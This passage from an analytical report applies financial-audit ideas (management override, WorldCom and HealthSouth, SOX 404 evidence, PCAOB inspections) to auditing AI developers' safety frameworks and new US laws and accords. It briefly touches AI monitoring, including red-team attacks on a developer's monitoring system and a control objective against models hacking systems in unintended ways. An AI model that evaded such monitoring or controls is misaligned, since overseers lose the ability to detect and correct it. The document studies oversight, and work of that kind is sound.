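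A criterion is relevant if it helps readers make decisions. This one clearly does, because customers and regulators would want to know whether a model's remaining risk was above the company's own limit.

To be complete, the criteria must not omit anything that could reasonably be expected to affect the readers' decisions, so completeness depends on who the readers are. Criteria that cover only deployed models may be enough for a customer who uses only those models, but not for a regulator concerned about the whole company, because a model can cause harm during internal tests.

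Criteria are reliable if different examiners would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. The commitment probably doesn't meet this standard. To apply it, an examiner has to estimate how much risk remains after the mitigations. For a filter against biological misuse, she would need to know how many people could get past it and what they could then do. Evaluations are still a poor guide to such real-world effects, so one competent examiner could rate the model "Medium" and another "High" from the same test results.

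Neutral criteria are free from bias. OpenAI itself drew the line at "Medium", which is a reason for caution. That does not disqualify the criterion, since the IAASB allows companies to develop their own. The criterion would become unsuitable if it made the report misleading, for instance if "Medium" included models that gave novices substantial help with a pathogen. The IAASB also thinks an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended readers helped to choose the criteria.

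Finally, readers have to be able to understand the results. "Medium" has a technical meaning, but a member of the public could easily take it to mean "acceptable". To address this, the auditor could print the company's definition beside her opinion.

Because the reliability test fails, the auditor probably could not accept an engagement to decide whether the mitigations had reduced the risk to "Medium". Limited assurance wouldn't help, since the measurement would be just as unreliable. But the IAASB allows an engagement on any part of the subject that has suitable criteria. She could examine whether OpenAI rated every model before deployment, whether it used its published method, and whether the mitigations it listed were switched on. Her report would need to state clearly that it did not cover whether those mitigations were enough.

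OpenAI could also have made the promise easier to audit by replacing "Medium" with a fixed test, such as whether a filter blocks at least 99% of a set of dangerous requests chosen by outside experts. Different examiners would then get nearly the same result. The criterion would be less relevant, though, because a determined attacker would also try requests outside the set.

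## Management override of controls

Suppose the wholesaler's finance chief needs a higher profit to earn his bonus. Early in January, he leaves the payment system alone and tells an accountant to cut last year's expenses by $3 million in the ledger. The rule that someone must approve every payment is a good one, and the approver has read every invoice. An auditor could test 59 payments or all 4,000 and find nothing wrong, because the false entry never went through the control she is testing.

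Tests of design miss management override because they assume that people follow the rules, and tests of operation miss it because they cover occasions when the control operated. COSO lists override as a limit of every internal control system, along with poor judgement, simple mistakes and collusion. The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, warns that fraudulent reporting often involves override of controls that "otherwise may appear to be operating effectively". Managers can order or ask staff to help them, and an auditor who hears the same false explanation from several people may reasonably believe it.

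### WorldCom's line costs

WorldCom paid other telephone companies to carry its customers' calls. These "line costs" made up about half of its expenses, and accounting rules required it to deduct them from profit at once. In 2001 its chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, began having staff record some of them as assets instead, as if the company had bought something of lasting value. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), in *Report of Investigation*, traced $3.5 billion of these entries over five quarters. In three of those quarters the entries turned a loss into a profit:

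| Quarter | Reported pre-tax profit | Line costs recorded as assets | Result without those entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2001 | $159 million | $560 million | $401 million loss |
| Fourth, 2001 | $401 million | $841 million | $440 million loss |
| First, 2002 | $240 million | $818 million | $578 million loss |

WorldCom had an ordinary process for approving capital spending, but these entries did not go through it. Accountants at headquarters made them after the quarter ended, including one for exactly $560,000,000 on 17 July 2001. The staff who tracked the company's assets then had to add them by hand. An auditor who tested the approvals for real equipment might have found nothing wrong with them.

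The WorldCom case involved poorly designed controls as well as management override. Accountants could enter hundreds of millions of dollars on the basis of an email or a spoken instruction, and Beresford and colleagues call the controls "sorely deficient". They also blame the auditor, Arthur Andersen, for relying on those controls without testing them enough. WorldCom's staff repeatedly refused to give Andersen access to the computerised ledger, and Andersen did not tell the audit committee. The company's internal auditors later found the entries through that ledger.

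### HealthSouth's small entries

HealthSouth ran more than 1,800 clinics, hospitals and other sites. According to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief*, it earned $9 million before tax in 2001 but reported $434 million. The SEC alleges that HealthSouth's accountants raised profit by lowering an estimate of how much insurers would refuse to pay, and balanced the books by inventing assets at individual sites. It also alleges that they knew the auditors questioned new assets at a site only above a certain amount, and kept the additions below it.

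The extra $425 million, spread over 1,800 sites, comes to about $236,000 per site. If the auditors' threshold had been $5,000, for example, about 48 entries below it at each site would have hidden the whole sum. The accountants labeled most of the false assets "AP Summary", so a search of every site's records could have exposed the total. But when the auditors asked for a ledger, the accountants allegedly gave them a copy in which they had replaced that label with the name of a specific asset. The auditors would have needed to take the data from the system themselves to see the original labels.

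### What auditors do about override

AS 2401 requires auditors to look for override even if the controls seem to work. One procedure is to examine journal entries, the individual records that make up the ledger. The auditor looks for round sums, entries made after the period closed, entries with little explanation, and entries by people who don't normally make them. WorldCom's $560 million entry had several of these features. HealthSouth's small entries would be harder to spot unless the auditor searched the complete ledger. Auditors don't always do this. The Auditor Liability Bulletin's *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025) lists common failings found by PCAOB staff, such as not checking that the set of entries was complete and not testing any entries that met the auditor's own criteria for fraud.

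The auditor also compares last year's estimates with what happened. If the wholesaler expects to lose $1 million a year to customers who don't pay, but loses about $1.5 million in each of three years, its managers may be choosing the estimate to make profits look higher. This review can reveal a bias that no single estimate would, but only after the actual losses are known.

The auditor asks what business purpose large and unusual transactions served. Suppose that on 30 December the wholesaler sells $2 million of pumps to a company owned by the finance chief's brother, then takes them back in January. The auditor would read the contract, find out who approved it and consider whether the buyer could have paid. These checks can catch a sham sale, but not an entry like WorldCom's, which needed no outside party.

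Companies can also have controls over override itself, and under paragraph .14 of AS 2201 the auditor evaluates whether they address this risk. These include controls over late entries and controls that reduce the pressure on managers to falsify results. The wholesaler might require a director to approve every late entry above $100,000, or stop tying the finance chief's bonus to a single year's profit. Paragraph .24 classes controls over override as entity-level controls, which apply across the whole company, and the PCAOB notes that a small company might rely on closer oversight by its audit committee. A manager who can pressure one approver can often pressure a second, and ICAEW's *Management override*, guidance from a British accountants' institute, considers it virtually impossible for such controls to be totally effective.

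An audit committee has authority over the finance chief, so auditors must report fraud by senior managers to it directly. WorldCom's committee acted promptly once it knew of the fraud, but it had met for as little as three to five hours a year and was unlikely to discover anything by itself. COSO's *Internal Control, Integrated Framework* (1992) says a strong, active board is often best able to correct an override, particularly when employees have good ways to pass information upwards.

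Many WorldCom employees knew or suspected that the accounts were wrong. Beresford and colleagues learned of only two complaints to the personnel department about unethical accounting. The company acted on neither, and both employees soon left. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act now requires audit committees to have a procedure for confidential complaints. Protected reporting can expose false entries that look correct on paper, because somebody had to make them, but it works only if employees trust the protection.

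Personal certification makes it harder for an executive to plead ignorance, though it doesn't directly detect anything. HealthSouth's chief executive, Richard Scrushy, swore on 14 August 2002 that the 2001 accounts contained no untrue statement of a material fact. The SEC alleges that, before he signed, worried colleagues discussed the oath with him and he agreed not to insist on inflated earnings in future. If so, the requirement influenced what he did next, though he still vouched for the old figures. Accounting Today's *SEC Poised to File Civil Charges Against Scrushy* describes him as the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and reports that a jury acquitted him on all counts. In a later civil case, a court ordered him to pay $81 million, according to the SEC's *Richard M. Scrushy*.

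### Override, waiver and amendment

COSO distinguishes override from "management intervention", in which managers depart from a control for a legitimate reason and usually do so openly. Some provision for this is necessary, because nobody can write rules for every event. AI developers also write their own safety frameworks, so a grader has to consider a further possibility, that managers will change the rule. Suppose a framework forbids releasing a model until its biological filter is on, the launch is on Friday, and the filter needs two more weeks. The managers could launch on time in three ways:

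- **Override:** the chief executive orders the release although the rule forbids it.
- **Waiver:** the framework allows a named officer to grant written exceptions, and she grants one for two weeks.
- **Amendment:** the company publishes a new version that requires the filter only for more capable models.

Users could get the same dangerous answers on Friday in all three cases, but only the override is a failure of adherence. A grader has to assess the other two under effectiveness, by asking how easily the framework allows exceptions and whether the new version is good enough.

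COSO counts an action as override only if its purpose is illegitimate, such as personal gain or making the company's performance look better. Motive would be a poor test for AI, because an executive who overrides a control may sincerely believe the model is safe. An examiner can more easily establish whether the rule in force allowed the decision and whether anyone recorded the reasons beforehand.

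### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and advises on whether they are adequate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override this group.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group advises, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. A chief executive who rejected the group's advice would be using a power the framework gives him, which is not override in the sense used here. The recommendation is therefore a criticism of the framework's design.

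OpenAI explained this arrangement in the 2023 version, which let the leadership decide without the advisory group so that the group could not "filibuster". Such a group can be slow or too cautious, and it helps to have one person who is accountable for the decision. But overriding the group is dangerous only when an executive releases a model that the group thought unsafe, because that puts other people at risk. Delaying a model that the group approved mostly costs the company money. OpenAI could let executives delay an approved model on their own but require the board's written consent to release one that the group thought unsafe.

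This would help only if the board were willing to refuse. WorldCom's directors were reluctant to challenge their chief executive even when they disagreed with him. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

### If a rival releases a riskier model

The April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A change that met these conditions would be a waiver, whereas an unannounced one would be an override.

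OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This is partly right. Suppose a filter would stop 90 people from misusing a model, but 80 of them could now use the rival's model instead. The filter would then prevent only ten people from causing harm, though that may still be worth doing.

The clause looks worse if every developer adopts it. Suppose three developers have safeguards that stop 90%, 80% and 40% of attacks. The first two could both weaken theirs until they stop just above 40%, and the least careful company would in effect set the standard for all three. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but outsiders, who could easily check whether OpenAI had made an announcement, would find it hard to check its judgement of overall risk.

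The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing competitors' actions. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed a pause in principle, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on verifiable terms. The proposals don't specify what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide, so an examiner can't yet test them.

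### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is an amendment because Anthropic made it openly and numbered the new version. If the company now keeps working on a model that the old policy would have stopped, its record of adherence will show no violation.

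Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is plausible, but every developer can make it about its rivals, and a pause would at least remove the risk from the company's own next model. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. Its reviewers describe the industry's retreat from such pledges as a "moving goalpost" that has "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

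A promise that a company would break under pressure gives false comfort. Suppose the old policy would have removed 90% of the risk if followed, but Anthropic had only a 30% chance of following it when it mattered. On average, it would have removed 27% of the risk. If Anthropic were 80% likely to follow the new policy, the new policy would be an improvement as long as it removed more than about 34% of the risk when followed. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the company can estimate the real ones well. But the example shows why a grader should consider both what a revision gives up and whether the company would have kept the original promise.

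Under paragraph .53 of AS 2201, auditors may disregard a control that the company has replaced only if the new control achieves the related objectives of the control criteria. If the wholesaler raised its approval threshold from zero to $1 million in November, the auditor would check both whether staff followed the new rule and whether it still prevented material errors. She would probably conclude that it didn't prevent them.

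An AI developer can change a control and its objective together, so a grader should judge the old and new versions against a level of risk she has chosen herself. She should also report how well the company followed the old version until it lapsed, and whether the old rule was about to constrain the company when the company changed it. An amendment made a year before any model reaches the threshold is less suspicious than one made the week after, although a company may discover that a rule is faulty only when it first has to apply it.

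### Which remedies have a counterpart in AI

Most of the remedies from finance could be adapted for AI developers:

| Remedy in finance | Possible counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Testing journal entries | Searching system logs for filters switched off, thresholds changed or releases made outside the usual process | The developer keeps the logs |
| Reviewing past estimates for bias | Comparing old risk ratings with later tests and incidents | There are few outcomes to compare |
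| Questioning unusual transactions | Asking why a model went out early, or to selected customers as a "preview" | Early access is often legitimate |
| Audit committee | A board committee that hears from safety staff without executives present | Directors may lack the expertise or the will to object |
| Protected reporting | A channel to the board or a regulator | Staff may not trust it |
| Personal certification | A signed statement by the chief executive that the company followed its framework | Vague rules make a false statement hard to prove |

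Searching system logs is the most promising approach, since a computer can check every change of settings. But accountants have an advantage over AI examiners because every entry in the books needs a matching one. To invent a profit, HealthSouth also had to record false assets, which investigators could find. A manager can cancel an AI evaluation without creating any record. The examiner therefore has to start from a complete list of models and the checks each should have had, then look for what is missing.

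Protected reporting also needs more than a written policy. The Future of Life Institute rates the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but believes Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company). An examiner should therefore read employees' contracts as well as the policy.

### Scoring exposure to override

A grader usually can't know whether managers will set a rule aside, but she can find out what would stop them. Let *b* be the chance that staff follow the framework when nobody senior objects, *q* the chance that managers will want to break it when it stands in their way, and *s* the chance that someone stops them. If these chances are independent, the probability of adherence when the rule matters is

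$$a = b\,[1 - q(1-s)]$$

Suppose *b* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.4. If the company's checks would stop only a quarter of attempts, *a* is about 0.67. If they would stop three quarters, *a* rises to about 0.86. Routine tests of operation measure *b*, so they would give the same result for both companies. The grader can't measure *s* precisely, but she can judge it roughly from what an executive would have to do to release a model against the advice of the safety staff:

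| Exposure | What the executive would have to do |
|---|---|
| Low | Get written consent from people outside management before the release |
| Moderate | Decide alone, but record the reasons and promptly inform a board that can reverse the decision |
| High | Decide alone, with no need for anyone outside management to find out |

She should apply the same scale to waivers and amendments and give the company the worst of the three results, because strict rules against override would achieve little if the chief executive could rewrite the framework just before a launch. If a framework does not specify who must agree, she should assume high exposure until the company shows otherwise. Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI's exposure on releases would be moderate if the board promptly learned of every decision that went against the Safety Advisory Group, and high if it did not.

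Written arrangements can still fail, so an examiner with inside access should ask for every case in which the safety staff objected to a release and find out what happened. If managers postponed a launch even though the delay hurt the company, that is good evidence that the checks work. If there are no objections on record, the examiner should ask the staff whether they never had reason to object or had learned that objecting was pointless.

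## What laws and pledges ask auditors to test

An examiner can learn what the safety staff objected to only if a law or agreement gives her access. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on AI safety frameworks, a federal bill was before Congress, and six companies had signed an accord with President Trump. Most of these texts require developers to follow their own frameworks, but few require anyone outside the company to judge whether following them would be enough.

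### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and carries no penalties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Most large companies have a similar arrangement for their financial accounts.

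The outside auditor is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An accountant would read this as a test of operating effectiveness. If a company intends to review only 1% of its test transcripts, and does so, its monitoring operates as intended, even though so small a sample would probably miss incidents like Anthropic's.

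"As intended" could also refer to the purpose of the controls. The first layer's controls, for example, should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An auditor who tested against that objective would be testing design as well. The accord doesn't specify which reading is right. It also contains no auditor qualifications, testing methods or duty to publish the results, according to an article in the National Law Review.

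The White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The auditors could therefore start work a month before they have any standards to apply. If each company writes its own standards, the auditors still won't have an outside standard for judging whether the controls are good enough.

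### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A developer that doesn't follow its framework violates the law, which is why the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a violation over GPT-5.3-Codex. But no auditor has to check compliance, so a breach may stay hidden until a watchdog or the company itself finds it.

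Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups New York's RAISE Act with California's law as rules that generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risks. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two more laws, which concern the auditors themselves. Under SB 813, a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. An examiner needs that expertise to test design. However, no developer has to hire one of these organizations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer might still want to, because a court hearing a claim that its model caused harm can consider an audit that followed a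 standard identified under the law. The court can treat such an audit as relevant but not conclusive.

The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers, and they must meet standards of independence. The state could remove an auditor who broke the rules from the register. This power would be useful if anyone sold AI developers empty reports like those Delve has been accused of producing, an accusation it denies.

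### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028 and apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

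The framework has to cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the risks of using models internally. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, so an honest description of a weak approach appears to satisfy the Act. The auditor checks whether the developer "substantially complied" with this section of the Act, which includes following the framework, and describes any material deviations. The Act's definitions don't cover "material", so auditors will have to decide whether a deviation, such as an evaluation three days late, is material.

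Besides covering adherence to the framework, the report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to implement the framework. If a framework promises that a safety officer will review every release, and she does but has no authority to stop one, the auditor could report full compliance and still criticise the control. The auditor would be judging whether the company is set up to keep its promises, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether those promises would keep risk acceptable.

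The auditor's access may also be too narrow. She gets "all materials reasonably necessary", but the Act does not mention staff or computer systems, so a developer could argue that she has no right to interview engineers or rerun an evaluation. The developer also chooses and pays her. It can't make her fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving her report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

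### The federal FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, separates the two questions more clearly than any of the state laws. It was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

"Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The auditor would have access to staff and systems as well as documents. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a federally licensed assessor to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are adequate. The assessor would report at least every six months, cover internal use of models, and identify any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness". An assessor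 who later found that a favourable conclusion no longer held would have seven days to report it.

Adequate means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This outside standard is difficult to apply. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, an expected loss of $10 billion. Its safeguards would pass if one assessor valued the benefits at $30 billion but fail if another valued them at $5 billion. The standard would therefore be hard to reconcile with the IAASB's test of reliability, under which different examiners should reach similar results. It also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even if the people at risk are not the people who benefit.

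The bill would fine very large developers for failing to hire an assessor, give the assessor access or respond to the findings, but not for a bad assessment alone. Later regulations would specify when these developers must fix a problem. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill might also end the Illinois audits. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says the bill would create a uniform national standard for auditing to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". Under that standard, auditors would still mainly test adherence for developers below the "very large" tier.

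### What developers have promised themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised outside reviews that no law requires. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that a third party would test adherence about once a year by reviewing whether the company had kept the policy's main procedural commitments. METR's published reviews instead test Anthropic's reasoning about risk, though the access METR gained in October could help with both kinds of test.

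OpenAI has pledged to match Anthropic on access and has agreements with four assessors. METR and Redwood tested the design of its monitoring system by attacking it. Transluce's review will not finish before mid-January 2027. None of this work checks every commitment in the Preparedness Framework.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promised in its 2025 framework an annual outside review of the framework itself. Such a review is also closer to a test of design than of operating effectiveness.

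State law and voluntary review therefore each leave out what the other tests. From 2028, Illinois auditors will check whether developers follow their frameworks, while current outside reviewers mostly examine whether particular safeguards and arguments are sound. Under the EU's code of practice, developers assess themselves on both questions.

| Instrument | Design | Operation | Who tests | When it applies | What is published |
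|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Unclear | Yes | Internal team and outside auditor | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | No duty to publish |
| California SB 53 | No | Duty to comply, but no audit | No required outside tester | In force | The framework |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No audit | No required outside tester | From 1 January 2027 | The developer's own disclosures |
| California SB 813 | Only if a developer asks | Only if a developer asks | Verifiers the state designates | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The criteria for verifiers |
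| California AB 1405 | No | No | Regulates auditors instead | From 1 January 2029 | A register of auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | Partly, through internal controls | Yes | Outside auditor | From 1 January 2028 | Summary and redacted report |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | The developer | Every 12 months, or sooner after warning signs | Summary of the framework, where needed to manage the risk |
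| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Partly, through internal controls | Yes | Outside auditor | Yearly, if Congress passes it | Summary and redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Yes | Yes | Outside auditor and licensed assessor | At least every six months for the assessor, if Congress passes it | Summaries and redacted reports |
| Reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI | Some safeguards and arguments | Not systematically | METR, Redwood, Transluce and others | Under way | Some reports, with redactions |

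### Auditing without a minimum standard

An audit of adherence can penalise the more careful company. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation could cost up to $1 million for each day it continues. A developer that promised monthly tests for biological capabilities and ran one 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, while one that promised tests "where appropriate" and ran none for a year might owe nothing and get a clean audit report. The bill requires regulators to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which might rule out a promise as vague as "where appropriate", but most of the topics it lists for those requirements are things a developer has to describe.

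Developers can also change the rule. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require them to publicly justify a material change within 30 days of making it. A developer could therefore weaken its framework on the day of a launch and give its reasons weeks later. Requiring the justification before the change takes effect would prevent this delay.

There is still a good case for leaving design to developers for now. While the science is unsettled, any danger threshold in a statute would be a guess, and companies might do exactly what it required and no more. Regulators would also struggle to keep up. The FRONTIER Act would give them 180 days to write their first requirements and have them review the rules at least once a year, whereas Anthropic revised its policy several times in 2026 alone. The National Law Review article warns that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete,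 and suggests that the law could instead require companies to show that they have effective controls and that qualified outsiders have tested them. Audits of adherence would at least begin a record of what developers do.

Uncertainty about which safeguards work best is a strong argument against writing particular filters or scores into law, but legislators could still set a minimum standard. They could require every framework to state the level of risk the developer accepts, the test it will use, the result that triggers a safeguard, and who can stop a release. They could also require auditors to list every commitment that is too vague to check.

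The FRONTIER Act offers another way to test design without writing the methods into law. Applicants for an assessor's licence would propose their own methods and explain how they would update them. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This would give assessors a reason to be strict, but developers would still choose which licensed assessor to hire, and the bill would shield assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

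## How well have internal control audits worked?

Illinois, the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord all borrow the idea of an outside auditor from finance. Researchers have had about twenty years to study whether auditors find weak controls in time. Auditors seem to miss most of the weaknesses that later force companies to correct their accounts, but companies with no outside audit of their controls may do worse.

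### How often the warning came first

An audit of controls helps investors most if it reveals a weakness before the accounts turn out to be wrong. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated (corrected accounts they had already published) and whose controls had been weak when the errors occurred. Only 32.4% had disclosed a material weakness in the control reports that accompanied the faulty accounts. The rest had reported that their controls were effective, and the share disclosing a weakness fell over time.

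The same researchers, with Biyu Wu, later studied 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to Global Compliance News (2015), 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand, and 314 of the other 525 acknowledged a problem afterwards. About 30% of the companies that acknowledged a problem had therefore done so before restating. The two samples probably overlap, so this doesn't independently confirm the first result.

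Both studies leave out the auditors' successes. If an auditor finds a weakness in October and the company fixes it before anything goes wrong, the company has nothing to restate and so never enters the sample. Hindsight may also exaggerate the auditors' failures. The PCAOB treats a restatement as an indicator of a material weakness, so a company that restates will tend to conclude that its controls were weak, even if an auditor could not easily have seen the problem. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to weaknesses that never lead to a restatement.

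If auditors catch 32% of all material weaknesses and one company in ten has one, a clean report lowers the chance of a weakness from 10% to only about 7%.

Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report their weaknesses if they were large, needed outside capital, or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. Companies were more likely to report them if the auditor had put in more effort, or if the managers or the auditor had recently changed. This fits the suspicion that auditors go easy on valuable clients, but large companies that buy a lot of consulting differ from others in many ways that could also explain the pattern.

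Regulators did little to encourage companies to disclose weaknesses. In the later study, according to the American Accounting Association, companies that restated their accounts were more likely to be penalized if they had previously reported weaknesses. This may be because an earlier report makes it easier to prove that managers knew of a problem. But a regulator that fined AI developers for the lapses they disclosed, without looking for undisclosed ones, would give them a good reason to disclose less.

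### What an outside audit adds

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated the savings and costs of exempting smaller companies from the outside audit of controls. They measured the savings by comparing how much audit fees rose at exempt and non-exempt companies from 2003 to 2014 (Free Writings, 2018).

Companies exempt from internal control audits saved an estimated $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But companies that failed to report weak controls also failed to fix them, which lowered their operating performance by an estimated $719 million. The missing disclosures also delayed a $935 million fall in their market value.

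The two costs should not be added together, because much of the $935 million moved from one investor to another. If a share worth $8 sells for $10 because the company is hiding a weakness, the buyer loses $2 and the seller gains $2. The $719 million is a better figure to compare with the fees, and is nearly twice as large as they are.

But the study was not an experiment, and exempt companies are smaller than the others. Nobody can directly observe which of them hid a weakness, so any such estimate depends on inference. The study is therefore moderate evidence that an outside audit finds problems managers don't report. It is weaker evidence about the SEC's proposal of May 2026, because the companies that would become exempt are larger than those that already are. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, also found that the fees are a greater burden on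 small companies.

An AI developer that assesses itself under the EU's code of practice is in much the same position as an exempt company.

### How often inspectors fault the audits

The PCAOB inspects a selection of audits every year. Its main measure is the share with a "Part I.A deficiency", which means that the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it gave it. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report these rates for the six largest firms:

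| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| The four firms above, combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB put the rate at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

These figures don't show what share of all audits are deficient, because inspectors mostly pick audits that look risky. In PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), for example, inspectors chose 48 of the 64 audits for their risk, 12 at random and four to look into particular topics. All eight deficient audits were among the 48 chosen for risk. Finding no deficiencies in the 12 random audits is encouraging, but with so few, the deficiency rate across KPMG's audits could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence.

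An audit deficiency doesn't prove that the company's accounts or controls were bad. Inspectors review only part of each audit and have no direct access to the company's books. The PCAOB did not classify any of KPMG's eight deficient audits as having an incorrect opinion. Similarly, an examiner who reports that an AI developer's filter was on without checking might be right, but her report would not be evidence that it was on.

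Auditors seem to find controls particularly hard to audit. In the KPMG findings, 15 of the 21 citations of auditing standards are to AS 2201. In four of the eight deficient audits, KPMG had not sufficiently tested the design or operation of the controls it selected. In four, possibly including some of the same audits, it had not tested any control over a significant risk. If a large firm has this much trouble with controls over stock and revenue, new AI examiners will probably make many mistakes too.

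The sharp improvement in 2025 is also open to doubt. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, calculates that the rate for the four largest firms would have been between 14% and 17%, not 8%, if the earlier trend had continued. He puts the probability that chance explains the drop from 2024 at 1 in 14,000, so either the audits or the inspections must have changed.

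Kramer suspects that the lower rates reflect changes in the inspections, though he admits that this is speculative. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's improvement, but not this year's. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) takes the lower rates as a sign that firms are fixing problems from earlier inspections.

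Outsiders can't settle this, because the PCAOB's dealings with the firms over draft findings are confidential. The PCAOB also cautions that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year. A body that inspects AI auditors could avoid part of the problem by examining a larger random sample with the same tests every year and publishing those results separately. It would also need a budget and a board that the industry's political allies could not easily change.

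### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nearly all accounting firms are paid by the companies they audit, so it is difficult to tell whether being paid this way distorts their audits. There is also rarely a second measurement to compare with the auditor's. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) had both a comparison group and a second measurement.

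In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the other rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), less than proper measurements would usually have cost, so some auditors probably did not take them.

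The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. They randomly placed about half in a new system and left the others in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
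- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the backchecks earned more.

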